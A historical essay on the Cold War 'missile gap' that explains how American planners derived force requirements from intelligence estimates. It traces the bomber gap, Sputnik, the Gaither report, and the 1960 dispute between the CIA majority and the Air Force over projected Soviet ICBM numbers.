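# The missile gap and worst-case intelligence estimates as drivers of force requirements

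## Force requirements and the intelligence estimates behind them

The missile gap was the belief, common among American officials, politicians and journalists between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union would field more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, and field them sooner. ICBMs are land-based missiles able to reach either country from the other. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), a February 1960 estimate by the US intelligence agencies, projected that 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs would be ready on launchers by the middle of 1961. The later count was four launchers at a single site, all for the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, according to an October 1963 estimate by the agencies, since published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

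The missile gap was a comparison between US missile strength as then programmed and estimates of future Soviet strength, which the CIA's retrospective account, *What was the Missile Gap?*, calls reasonable but erroneous. The estimates mattered because they fed into decisions about what to build. Those decisions depended on force requirements, meaning the number and kind of weapons that a planner says the country needs to carry out a stated task against a stated enemy force.

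### How planners derive a requirement

Planners derive a force requirement in four steps. First, they state the task, such as landing 100 nuclear weapons on an attacker's territory after absorbing a surprise attack. Second, they estimate the enemy force that would make the attack. Third, they work out how many of their own weapons would survive it, and how many of those would launch and reach their targets. Finally, they add a margin for possible errors.

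Suppose, using invented numbers, that each American weapon stands alone at its own site, that the enemy fires one missile at each of M sites, and that each missile has an even chance of destroying its target. A force of N weapons then has N − M/2 left on average. If four in five of the survivors work and arrive, and the planner needs 100 to arrive, then 0.8 × (N − M/2) = 100, which gives N = 125 + M/2. The planner needs 127 weapons against 4 enemy missiles and 225 against 200. Adding a 10 per cent margin raises those figures to about 140 and about 250. The task and the weapons are the same in both cases, so the planner orders about 110 more weapons only because the intelligence estimate of enemy missiles is higher.

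The effect of an estimating error on the force requirement depends on how easily the enemy can destroy the weapons. If the planner moves them into concrete silos that cut each attacking missile's chance of destroying one to one in ten, the formula becomes N = 125 + M/10, and the same mistake adds about 20 weapons to the requirement before the margin. The error can have a much larger effect if the aim is to destroy Soviet missiles before they launch. Every launcher in the estimate is then a target, so 200 launchers require fifty times as many weapons as 4.

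An annex to the February 1960 estimate contains one of the fullest calculations of force requirements on record, though the requirements were Soviet rather than American. To judge how many missiles Soviet planners would want, CIA and the other agencies worked out how many they would need to cripple America's retaliatory forces. The analysts used the estimated accuracy, warhead yield and reliability of the Soviet ICBM to find how many missiles would give 90 per cent assurance of severe damage to one target, then multiplied by the number of targets. They raised the total to allow for missiles out of service at any given moment, about a quarter of them in 1961, and added another 15 to 20 per cent for testing, training and wear.

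The middle step of that procedure uses ordinary probability. If each missile has a chance p of destroying its target, and missiles succeed or fail independently, then n missiles have a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n. Each additional point of assurance therefore takes more missiles than the last. This roughly matches the analysts' estimate that lowering the standard from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the number of missiles on launcher, and lowering it to 50 per cent would cut the number to a third.

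For mid-1961 the simplest version of the task covered 76 aiming points: 63 bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC, the American long-range bomber force), 9 unprotected ICBM sites and 4 command installations. The analysts did not know how accurate or reliable the Soviet missile was, so they calculated the requirement twice. At the best performance the evidence allowed, half the missiles would land within 2.2 nautical miles of the target and 80 per cent would complete the flight without failure, so the task took 225 missiles on launcher, or about three for each target. At the worst, the figures were 3.7 nautical miles and 62 per cent, and the task took 470 missiles, or about six for each target. Uncertainty about the missile's performance therefore doubled the requirement, even with the same targets and standard of success. The estimate also changed between drafts. *Soviet Capabilities for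 Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the State Department's advance copy of the conclusions, gave the agencies' figure for almost the same task as 400 to 500 missiles.

The analysts took the targets in this calculation from approved American programmes, assuming that the United States would carry them out and that Soviet planners could guess them fairly well from open sources. Including naval bases and the protected missile sites due by mid-1961 raised the requirement to between 480 and 1,340 Soviet missiles. The analysts thought Moscow unlikely to attempt even the lower figure. Still, an American decision to build silos affected American estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union would want, and those estimates were then used in American planning.

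### Why the survival step was frightening

In the late 1950s the United States relied chiefly on the weapons most exposed to a surprise attack. Strategic Air Command's bombers stood on open airfields, and the first American ICBMs were going onto unprotected pads. A first strike opens a nuclear war and aims to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them, while a second strike is the retaliation the victim can still launch. RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had warned in the mid-1950s that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent a sizeable American retaliation, and it expected a Soviet ICBM by 1960 or 1961.

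Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, made the argument famous in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He wrote that one outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many supersonic jets and ballistic missiles on the ground. Deterrence therefore depended on being able to strike back after an attack, which a government could not judge well from a prewar count of its weapons. An editorial commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, agreed that what counted was what the country would have left. It concluded that deterrent strength had to be overwhelming, but that is only one remedy. In the formula above, a planner can raise N, or can lower the attacker's chance of a kill by dispersing the weapons, hardening their shelters or keeping some of them in the air and at sea.

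Missiles changed the problem because of their speed. A bomber needed hours to cross the Arctic. American early warning and alert procedures were good enough, in the agencies' view, that Soviet bombers could not reach SAC's bases in time to prevent a large retaliation. An ICBM needed about half an hour. A fairly small number of fast weapons might therefore do what a much larger bomber fleet could not, as the agencies' own figures for mid-1961 suggested:

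| Soviet ICBMs on launcher | Assurance of severe damage to SAC's operational bases, best missile | The same, worst missile |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 85 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 200 | 95 per cent | 70 per cent |

At most 50 missiles on launcher would be needed for at least 70 per cent assurance of getting a warhead over each of the 25 largest American urban areas. The difference between 50 and 200 missiles mattered because of the bombers.

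The analysts' full judgment was less alarming than the percentages in the table. The percentages measure bases hit, and a bomber already in the air when its base is destroyed can still fly to its target. The calculations also assumed complete surprise and a salvo launched within minutes of schedule, a precision the analysts called improbable. Even if the attack went as planned, they wrote, Moscow would have to expect retaliation from any aircraft on airborne alert and from carriers and missile submarines at sea. In a period of tension, SAC would raise its alert and the attacker's odds would worsen. The agencies saw 1961 as the most favourable moment for the Soviet Union, because there would be many more protected American missile sites after that.

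### The vocabulary of an estimate

Arguments about the Soviet force often depended on which kind of number a speaker meant. The examples here all come from the February 1960 estimate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | The value that analysts think most likely | 350 to 450 Soviet ICBMs on launcher in mid-1963 |
| Worst-case estimate | A value near the dangerous end of what the evidence allows, used in place of the best estimate | A planner sizes US forces for mid-1963 against 640, the Air Force's figure |
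| Capability | What a rival could build if it tried | The agencies generally agreed that Soviet industry could produce those 640 |
| Intention | What a rival has decided to build | Most of the agencies thought Moscow wanted a substantial deterrent and saw no sign of a crash programme |
| On launcher | Missiles ready on a pad or in a silo | 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
| In inventory | All missiles held, including spares and reloads | 175 to 270 in mid-1961 |

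The same number can be a best estimate to one person and a worst case to another. Air Force intelligence offered 640 as the likely Soviet force. A civilian who thought 400 more probable, and who planned against 640 for safety's sake, would be using it as a worst case. (The "best" and "worst" missiles in the calculation above are something else again: the best missile is the one that performs best for the Soviet Union, and so the more dangerous one for the United States.)

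Capability is usually easier to discover than intention. Factories, test flights and steel output leave traces, whereas a decision about how many missiles to order may be known only in a few offices in Moscow. The analysts conceded that they had no direct intelligence of Soviet intentions and programmes for strategic forces, and no direct evidence of what an operational launch site would look like. They inferred intentions from Soviet doctrine, the unhurried pace of test firings and what a sensible planner would want. Much of the later dispute concerns this inference. Someone who distrusts it can rely on capability alone and assume that the rival will build whatever it can. The worst case then replaces the best estimate, often without anyone saying so.

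The difference between missiles on launcher and missiles in inventory matters because only a missile with a launcher can join the opening salvo, which was the threat to the bombers. According to a history by CIA (1975), two of the estimates that the agency scheduled for late 1959 were the first to treat the number of launchers as more important than the total number of missiles. Readers could still create a false gap by mixing the two counts. For mid-1963, the Air Force estimated 640 Soviet missiles on launcher and 800 in inventory, while the majority estimated 350 to 450 on launcher. Comparing the Air Force's 800 with the majority's figure would make the Soviet force look roughly twice as large, but part of the increase would be spare missiles.

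### Who wrote the estimates, and how an agency could dissent

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question important to national policy. NIEs date from 1950, when General Walter Bedell Smith, as Director of Central Intelligence, set up an Office of National Estimates inside the CIA. The Director ran the CIA and presided over the intelligence arms of the State Department, the armed services and other bodies.

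The Office followed a routine in producing estimates. Once the agencies' chiefs had approved a topic, it circulated terms of reference, a list of the questions the estimate should answer, whether or not anyone had the facts. Each agency sent in a contribution written by its specialists. A small board of senior officials, most of them generalists with no administrative duties, worked with the Office's staff to turn these into a draft and argued over it with the agencies' representatives. The text then went to the Director and to the chiefs meeting as a group, which by 1960 was called the United States Intelligence Board.

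The Director had the final say on the estimate. The chiefs could try to persuade him but could not outvote him, and he could not compel them to agree. A chief who still disagreed recorded his view in a footnote. Alexander (2007), in *An Intelligence Role for the Footnote*, notes that intelligence officers used "footnote" very differently from scholars, mainly to mean a major disagreement with an otherwise agreed estimate.

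The Director submitted the February 1960 estimate with the concurrence of eight members of the Board, including the intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The FBI's member abstained because the subject lay outside his jurisdiction. The Air Force chief nevertheless rejected the majority's account of Soviet aims, arguing in a footnote that Moscow was after "decisive military superiority". He expected the Soviets to have 185 missiles on launcher in mid-1961, which was within the agreed range. But he expected 385 in mid-1962, against the majority's 250 to 350, and 640 in mid-1963, against their 350 to 450. The Army and Navy intelligence chiefs leaned towards the low end of the agreed range, while those of the State Department, Joint Staff and Air Force leaned towards the high end.

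The intelligence agencies tried to finish their yearly estimates of Soviet military strength in November or December, in time for the defence budget. Officials who consulted this estimate to learn what Soviet force to plan against found the majority's figures in the main text and, a few lines below, higher figures backed by the Air Force's chief of intelligence.

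## The bomber gap, Sputnik and the first missile estimates, 1955–1958

The forerunner of the missile gap was the bomber gap, the mistaken belief in the mid-1950s that the Soviet Union was building long-range jet bombers faster than the United States. American analysts were still correcting their bomber figures when the first Soviet ICBM flew, and their explanation for why the predicted bombers had not appeared made a large Soviet missile force seem more likely.

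### The bomber gap

In July 1955, at the Aviation Day display at Tushino airfield near Moscow, ten of the new M-4 jet bombers, which NATO called Bisons, flew past the reviewing stand, turned round out of sight and flew past again with eight more. Western observers counted 28 aircraft instead of 18. Analysts took this as a sign that Soviet factories were already producing the Bison in quantity. Using the number of aircraft seen and the factory space, they projected a Soviet fleet of 800 bombers by 1960, assuming that output would climb as it usually does when a plant settles into a new model.

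The next year's evidence seemed to support this. The U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956, and in July a U-2 photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts multiplied that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases, but the whole Bison fleet was at that one airfield. As late as November 1957, the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 150 to 250 heavy bombers by 1958 and as many as 600 within a few years. Soviet factories built 93 Bisons in all before production stopped in 1963. The aircraft lacked the range to attack most of the United States and return, and most became tankers or patrol aircraft.

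The Air Force used the estimates to press for faster production of its new jet bomber, the B-52. In 1956 Congress voted it about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. From its study of the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, the Air Force had concluded that air defences would always let too many attackers through and that money was better spent on a larger striking force. It therefore treated a bigger Soviet fleet as a reason to build a bigger American one, although B-52s could not shoot down Soviet Bison bombers. The Air Force eventually bought nearly 750 B-52s.

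The bomber estimates were corrected only gradually. Reports from the factories suggested that output had slowed, and in April 1958 Sherman Kent, head of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wrote that the Bison programme appeared to be winding down. Air Force intelligence replied in May that three factories that no U-2 had yet photographed might be building the missing aircraft. In December 1959 a British U-2 pilot photographed one of those factories and one of the suspected bases, and the pictures showed neither the bombers nor the capacity to build them.

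### Sputnik and the estimate of December 1957

In November 1957 the Security Resources Panel (1957), a group of outside experts brought together by Eisenhower's science advisers, offered another explanation for the Soviet Union's low production of long-range jet bombers in recent months. The panel concluded that Moscow was probably accepting a temporary risk while it shifted much of its effort to ballistic missiles. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file built around a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, an agency official, lists the same inference among the influences on the missile estimates. The inference was sensible, since Soviet leaders did favour missiles, but it let analysts keep the assumption that had just proved wrong for bombers, that Moscow would build as much as it could, and apply it to missiles.

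In March 1957 the *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957), a CIA review of the agencies' first missile estimate, described firm evidence about Soviet missiles as "still extremely meager". It warned that agreement between one estimate and the next did not show that either was right. On 27 August Pravda published TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957). Three weeks later the agencies concluded, in CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957), that the Soviet Union had probably flown two ICBM test vehicles, on 21 August and 7 September. On 4 October a rocket launched from the ICBM test site at Tyura Tam in Kazakhstan put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. A second, much heavier satellite followed on 3 November.

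Analysts estimated the rockets' power from the weight of the satellites. They judged that a rocket able to orbit the first Sputnik, which reportedly weighed 185 pounds, could also carry a 2,000-pound warhead at least 3,800 nautical miles, far enough to reach parts of the United States. From the second satellite's reported weight of 1,120 pounds, they inferred either a larger rocket with a range of 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles or the first rocket with a third stage added. Neither launch proved that the Soviet Union could hit a target, because a rocket can miss its planned orbit by a margin that would make a missile useless. The analysts judged accuracy from what they knew of shorter-range Soviet missiles, whose guidance they thought was already good enough to adapt.

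On 10 December the intelligence chiefs approved the conclusions of a special estimate, SNIE 11-10-57, later released as CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). The agencies expected a first operational capability, which they defined as ten prototype missiles with trained crews at finished sites, between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after that and 500 "about two or at most three years" after the first ten. A briefing note of the following day, CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), dated the 500 missiles to between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Stoertz's review gives mid-1960 to mid-1961, which fits the wording less well. In 1954 the agencies had expected a Soviet ICBM to be ready for series production in about 1963, and until the autumn of 1957 they had expected the first operational unit in 1960 or 1961. Two satellites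 and two probable missile tests led them to make that date about two years earlier.

The analysts had some evidence for their date for the first ten missiles. Soviet crews had fired at least 300 short- and medium-range missiles from an older range since mid-1953, 22 of them in August 1957, with few apparent failures. From this the analysts reasoned that the ICBM would need 20 to 50 test flights, that the pace could reach three or four a month, and that the programme could finish between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They disagreed about whether these test flights had begun. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff thought that the August and September flights had mainly tested satellite launchers and that flight tests of a specific ICBM had not yet started. He expected the first ten missiles in about mid-1959.

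The analysts chose a programme of 500 missiles and 50 sites "arbitrarily", to find out whether the Soviet economy could bear it. They wrote that they did not know which factories were working on the ICBM and had no direct evidence of launching sites or of preparations to produce the missile in quantity. They thought a peak output of about 40 missiles a month would fit such a programme, and factories would need 10 to 14 months to reach that rate from six or seven a month. Since crews would use up missiles in training and tests, total output might exceed 700 by the time 500 had reached their sites.

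Under those assumptions, output would climb steadily from 6.5 to 40 missiles a month over a year and then stay there, and the 700th missile would leave the factory after a little under two years. With a peak of ten a month, reaching 700 would take about six years. The timetable therefore depended on the peak rate, which the analysts had chosen to suit the programme they were testing. In the versions with fixed sites, each launch position had one missile ready to fire and another in store, so even the full programme would have put only 250 missiles on launchers.

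The analysts put the programme's initial cost at the equivalent of between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, depending on how well the sites could withstand an attack, and judged this well within Soviet means. The estimate's conclusions accordingly state that the Soviet Union "could probably" have 500 missiles by the dates given. But the first conclusion was that Moscow would seek "a substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible", and a footnote defined a substantial capability as 500 missiles. Together, the conclusion and the footnote amounted to a forecast that Moscow would seek 500 missiles as rapidly as possible, although the analysts had no evidence that it planned such a programme.

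### The Gaither report

The Security Resources Panel had reported to Eisenhower on 7 November, four days after the second Sputnik and a month before the special estimate. Its report is usually called the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the panel's work began as one of several studies of civil defence and fallout shelters. The panel, which drew on more than ninety people, also examined whether SAC's bombers could survive a surprise attack, and this became its main concern.

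The panel found nothing in Soviet policy since 1945 to refute the view that Moscow was expansionist and arming beyond its defensive needs, so it based its findings on estimates of what the Soviet Union could do. This put the burden of proof on anyone who expected Soviet restraint. With an economy a little over a third the size of the American one, the Soviet Union was spending about as much as the United States on its armed forces and heavy industry combined. The panel warned that if Soviet military spending kept growing at the pace of the 1950s while American spending stayed flat, the Soviet Union might be spending twice as much as the United States within a decade.

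The panel judged that until 1959 or early 1960 the chief danger was a surprise attack by bombers, which SAC could counter by keeping enough aircraft ready to take off at short notice. After that, Soviet ICBMs would probably be in service before the United States could detect a missile attack or had any protected bomber bases, and SAC "could be completely vulnerable". This period would last until 1961 or 1962. The panel conceded that the government had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and urged it to collect more intelligence even at some risk.

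To guard against a first strike, the panel recommended both protecting the force and enlarging it. It wanted faster take-off, more bases, blast shelters and missile defences around airfields so that more bombers would survive. It also proposed 600 ICBMs instead of 80, and 240 intermediate-range missiles (IRBMs) instead of 60. The IRBMs could reach the Soviet Union only from overseas bases. The measures for SAC and the missile force would cost $19 billion over five years, and air defence and fallout shelters for the population another $25 billion.

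The panel justified the missile increases as a match for the expected Soviet force. An appendix, later printed in Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), gives 600 as the number of missiles the United States could plan to have by the end of fiscal 1963, limited mainly by how fast it could prepare sites and crews. The Soviet 500 and the American 600 were thus both estimates of what a determined government could build. Within months the 600 figure had become a force requirement. The U.S. Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958), a February memorandum to the Pentagon's director of guided missiles, lists the Gaither recommendation "that a force of 600 ICBMs is required" first among the factors behind the service's plans.

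### What Eisenhower accepted and refused

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records Eisenhower objecting to the panel's programme because of its cost and politics, but not challenging its forecast of Soviet missiles. He asked how much of the national product Americans would agree to give up, and whether the panel wanted to bring back the economic controls that his administration had abolished. He pointed out that Congress had already cut his defence budget request. He said that the country should neither panic nor grow complacent, and remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people, which an American government could not do.

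Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected to the shelters. He said that if the United States protected its own people from fallout and the Europeans could not do the same, it would lose its European allies. He also argued that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was greatest, and that spending too much on arms could therefore lose the political and economic contest. But he agreed emphatically with the panel that the United States had to preserve its ability to retaliate no matter what.

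The Defense Department's answer came in January 1958. The State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* compares its plans with the panel's proposals:

| Measure | Gaither panel | Defense Department plans, January 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs by the end of fiscal 1963 | 600 | 130 |
| IRBMs | 240 by the end of 1960 | 120 by early 1960 |
| Bombers able to take off before a bomber attack | About 500 | 515 by mid-1959, up from 157 |
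| Bombers ready to escape a missile attack | Adequate numbers within 7 to 22 minutes | One-fifth of SAC within 15 minutes by mid-1960 |
| Blast shelters for bombers | Yes | No |

The department rejected only one of the 26 recommendations outright, the one for blast shelters. It argued that shelters would leave the runways exposed and that alert and dispersal would protect SAC better for the money. It planned to spend a total of $2.64 billion above the $38 billion level over fiscal 1958 and 1959, while the panel's full programme would have added $4.7 billion in fiscal 1959 alone.

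In its foreword to the 1976 reprint, the Joint Committee on Defense Production concluded that the report had no immediate effect on strategic programmes beyond a slight rise in spending. This conclusion fits the missile figures better than the bomber figures, though SAC had already worked out its alert plan and might have carried it out without the panel. Eisenhower's choice left him less exposed to a mistaken estimate, because a bomber that can take off within minutes is useful whether the enemy has ten missiles or 100, while 600 ICBMs bought to match a Soviet force make sense only if that force appears.

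His choice still carried a risk. The State Department's briefing note compared the 100 ICBMs that the Soviet Union might have by mid-1959, the earliest date in the agencies' range, with the ten ICBMs and at most 45 IRBMs that the United States would have by then. The first radar station for detecting a missile attack would not be working until late 1959. An official who planned for the earliest date would therefore expect a ten-to-one Soviet lead in ICBMs.

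### Khrushchev's claims

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, date the Soviet distortions to January 1957, before the first successful test. American analysts had some reason to believe Soviet claims. The TASS announcement of August 1957 had been true, and the agencies noted in the December estimate that such statements generally rested on actual performance or assured capability. On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev declared that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". This was untrue, but according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, two CIA papers that year, one of them for the White House, accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

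Khrushchev's missile claims gave him some of the standing of a large missile force without the cost of building one. He made them while pressing the Western powers over Berlin, with a six-month deadline for a German peace treaty. NATO held together, the campaign faded in the first half of 1959, and he had little concrete to show for the bluff. The claims also helped his opponents in Washington argue for more weapons. Bird and Bird, drawing on the journalist Fred Kaplan, point out that Americans who wanted a larger defence budget, a tougher foreign policy or grounds to attack the administration had their own reasons to repeat what he said.

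### From what Moscow could build to what it would build

The bomber and missile estimates shared an error. Analysts had good evidence that the Soviet Union had a working aircraft or rocket and the industry to build it in quantity. They calculated how many it could produce and assumed it would produce that many. They had almost no evidence of how many Soviet leaders planned to build, and both times the leaders chose to build fewer. They gave up on the Bison, whose range had disappointed them. According to CIA's review, at some point in 1958 they decided to deploy only a small number of the cumbersome first ICBM and to press on with its successors.

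The analysts knew they had little evidence. Stoertz wrote that they would have preferred to make no numerical projections, but made them because the threat was so important and American defence planners needed figures. They also reasoned that missile sites might exist even though they had no firm evidence of any. This was sound, given how little of the Soviet Union they could observe, but it meant that finding nothing could hardly lower the estimate. Some officials saw little harm in estimating too high. When the National Security Council discussed Soviet missiles in 1958, one participant said that "it might be well" to overestimate them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of discussion at the 365th NSC meeting of the NSC*, so long as the Council kept the possibility in mind.

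American radars and listening posts could detect Soviet test flights, which provided a check on the estimates. The December 1957 timetable required at least 20 test flights before the first missiles entered service. By November 1958, according to Parkinson and Potter, the Soviet Union had made ten. The agencies moved their dates back over the next two years, but the estimators meant the adjustments to be gradual.

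## How the missile estimates of 1959 and 1960 were made and disputed

By the summer of 1959 American analysts had spent two years looking for Soviet ICBM launch sites and could confirm none apart from the test range at Tyura Tam. Defence planners still needed to know how many missiles to expect, so the analysts reasoned from the pace of Soviet test flights, what Soviet planners would need in a war and what a Soviet factory could probably produce. Their February 1960 estimate, NIE 11-8-59, projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launcher by mid-1961.

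### Fewer test flights than expected

In August 1959 Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, called on the Hyland panel. The panel, named after Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, consisted of missile specialists from industry, research laboratories and the armed services' missile programmes. They heard briefings on U-2 photographs, activity at the test ranges and the radio signals that Soviet rockets sent in flight.

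The panel drew its most important inference from the number of Soviet test launches. By its previous meeting, in November 1958, the Soviet Union had flown ten ICBM tests, and the members expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. According to Parkinson and Potter, the Soviet Union flew only 15 more. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, that Moscow could deploy only about ten missiles in the short term, and that it would deploy no more than 400 to 500, possibly by late 1962.

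A government rushing a missile into service would have tested it faster, so the slow pace of testing was good evidence against a crash programme. But test flights mainly show how quickly engineers are perfecting a missile, and little about how many their government has ordered. The panel's ceiling was close to the 500 missiles that the agencies had picked arbitrarily in December 1957, but for a later date.

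The panel asked whether Moscow was favouring space flight over missiles, and whether it was already testing a second type of ICBM. It saw no sign of a second type, and SS-6 flights were continuing, so it did not doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6. But the slow test programme fits equally well with the Soviet decision of 1958 to field only a few of these missiles. The panel even identified a likely first deployment site at Polyarnyy Ural in northern Russia, where analysts had detected construction like that at Tyura Tam. The Soviets abandoned work at Polyarnyy Ural during 1959.

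### A requirement and a production schedule

Edward Proctor, a CIA official on loan to the Office of National Estimates, did most of the work on NIE 11-8-59. His team began by asking what Soviet planners would need. In the advance copy of the conclusions, CIA put that need at 400 to 500 missiles on launcher. The analysts thought the Soviet Union could reach such a figure by mid-1961 only through a crash programme, which would take resources from projects that Soviet leaders valued and provoke American countermeasures. They saw no sign of such a programme and doubted that Moscow would spend so much on a force that could not prevent American retaliation.

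The crash-programme argument was weaker by the time the final text appeared. In January 1960 the agencies revised their view of the missile's accuracy and reliability, and the requirement fell to 225 if the missile performed at its best, only slightly more than the analysts expected Moscow to have. In the final text they therefore applied the argument to the larger task, which included naval bases and protected missile sites. Although the requirement had changed a great deal, the projection for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 in both versions, which suggests that the projection depended very little on the requirement.

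CIA's analysts based the estimate on assumptions about Soviet production and construction. They supposed that the Soviet Union had its first ten missiles in service on 1 January 1960, a date they adopted "for planning purposes". They also supposed that one large assembly plant, already building about three test missiles a month, would reach 15 a month a year later, and that construction crews would work up to finishing nine launchers a month. They assumed that the Soviet Union would build launchers only for missiles in working order.

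The number of launchers determined how fast the estimated force grew. The schedule had 35 launchers ready in mid-1960. Adding nine a month, or 108 a year, gives about 140 in mid-1961 and 250 in mid-1962, the low ends of the published ranges.

The high ends of the estimates assumed a second plant, whose missiles would start reaching operational units six to nine months after the first plant's. The analysts had a precedent for this delay in the Badger, a medium-range bomber that Soviet factories started building at Kazan in August 1953, Kuybyshev in June 1954 and Voronezh in January 1955. With two plants, the Soviet Union could have 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 and 450 two years later. But it would need up to 100 launching facilities under construction at once in the second half of 1960, and the analysts could not confirm even one.

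The analysts modelled the production schedule on existing and planned American missile programmes, adjusted for what they knew or assumed about Soviet practice. They made no allowance for serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, though they acknowledged that such delays were usual. Moving the starting date three months earlier would have added 25 to 50 missiles on launcher by mid-1961. Even the low figure therefore depended on the programme starting on time, using a whole factory and running smoothly, and the analysts had no schedule for the possibility that the Soviet government wanted only a handful of these missiles.

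Parkinson and Potter set the projections beside the numbers that analysts later established:

| Date | Agreed range, on launcher | Air Force dissent | Later count of Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

For mid-1961 the bottom of the agreed range was 35 times the real number. The Air Force's estimate of 185 lay inside that range, so all the agencies were wrong about the year that frightened people most, and the formal dissent concerned only later years. For mid-1963 the agreed range was four to five times the real number of 91 launchers, and the Air Force's figure was seven times. The majority's improvement was partly luck, since most of the 91 launchers held newer missiles that the Soviet Union had not yet begun to test when the analysts made their estimate.

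### Why the Air Force expected 640

Major General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief, disagreed with the majority about the purpose of the Soviet missile programme. Most of the agencies thought Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack, and to strike first if it saw one coming. Walsh thought Soviet leaders wanted a superiority so great that they could impose their will by threat, or destroy the United States as a world power while suffering only acceptable damage themselves. He accepted in the final version of the estimate that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, and he did not claim in the text to have seen launch sites that the others had missed.

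Walsh gave a reason for expecting the Soviets to build well beyond what deterrence required. Soviet planners would want a large margin of safety because they would know that their calculations might be wrong. If they meant to use their missiles to press political demands, they would also expect the West to grow desperate and perhaps attack first. Walsh was assuming that Soviet planners would prepare for their worst case, much as an American planner who adopted his figure would be preparing for the worst case in Soviet missile numbers.

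He also rated the missile's reliability higher than most of his colleagues did. Greater reliability would by itself have reduced the number of missiles the Soviet Union needed, so his larger numbers came from the goal he attributed to Soviet leaders. In the advance copy, he had extended the projection by a year, to 880 missiles on launcher by mid-1964.

The majority agreed that Moscow would like decisive superiority but doubted that it could get it. In a companion estimate approved on the same day, the agencies judged that cost, risk and uncertainty would keep the Soviet Union from building a force able to win a general war with acceptable losses. Walsh replied that the physical difficulties would almost certainly not be the limiting factor. The argument was about what Soviet leaders would order in 1962, so photographs of launch sites could not have settled it in 1960.

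### The change of yardstick

The argument reached Congress before the agencies had approved the final text. In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy had testified that the Soviet Union "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". On 22 January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told a closed session of the House Armed Services Committee that there was no missile gap. He explained that the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do.

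A week later two Senate bodies, both chaired by Lyndon Johnson, questioned Dulles in a closed session that Parkinson and Potter call the roughest of the missile-gap hearings. Johnson wanted to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles answered repeatedly that the lower figures reflected new information about the Soviet programme, not only a new yardstick. He showed that 15 of the 21 successful Soviet flights of at least 3,500 nautical miles had taken place in 1959, and described the testing as measured and orderly. He also told the senators that the Air Force expected the Soviet missile force to grow much faster, particularly after 1962.

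Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, asked whether Dulles did not know how many Soviet rockets had failed before leaving the pad or did not want to say. Dulles said that information about failures came from highly sensitive sources, and that the agencies learned little about rockets that never got off the ground. The committees' special counsel, Edwin Weisl, kept up a hard cross-examination until 5.35 p.m.

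Gates and Dulles were each partly right. The slow pace of testing did point to a smaller force, but the agencies had also changed what they were estimating. The figure of 500 missiles in December 1957 had begun as a test of what the Soviet Union could build. By 1960 the agencies were estimating the probable programme, though they still agreed that Soviet industry could produce 640 missiles on launcher by mid-1963. Senators who thought it safer to plan against capability could therefore adopt the Air Force's number without disputing any facts. When they compared McElroy's possible three-to-one lead with Gates's denial, they could reasonably suspect that the administration had lowered its estimate of the threat by changing the definition.

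A clearer estimate would have given both the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. Roger Hilsman, head of State Department intelligence under the next administration, asked for both numbers in a footnote of June 1961. With both, readers could have seen how much of a change in the estimates came from new evidence and how much from asking a different question.

Outside the hearings, powerful people supported the high estimates. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's retaliatory forces. Symington, Johnson, Henry Jackson and John Kennedy, all Democratic senators, often supported Air Force generals who challenged Eisenhower's defence policy. The columnist Joseph Alsop campaigned on the missile gap in print. In September 1961 he wrote that the earlier maximum, which was the top of the agreed range,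 had been about 200 Soviet missiles, "just about enough" for Moscow to consider a surprise attack. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes how analysts can be right to give a range and politicians can then quote whichever end suits them.

### The search for launch sites

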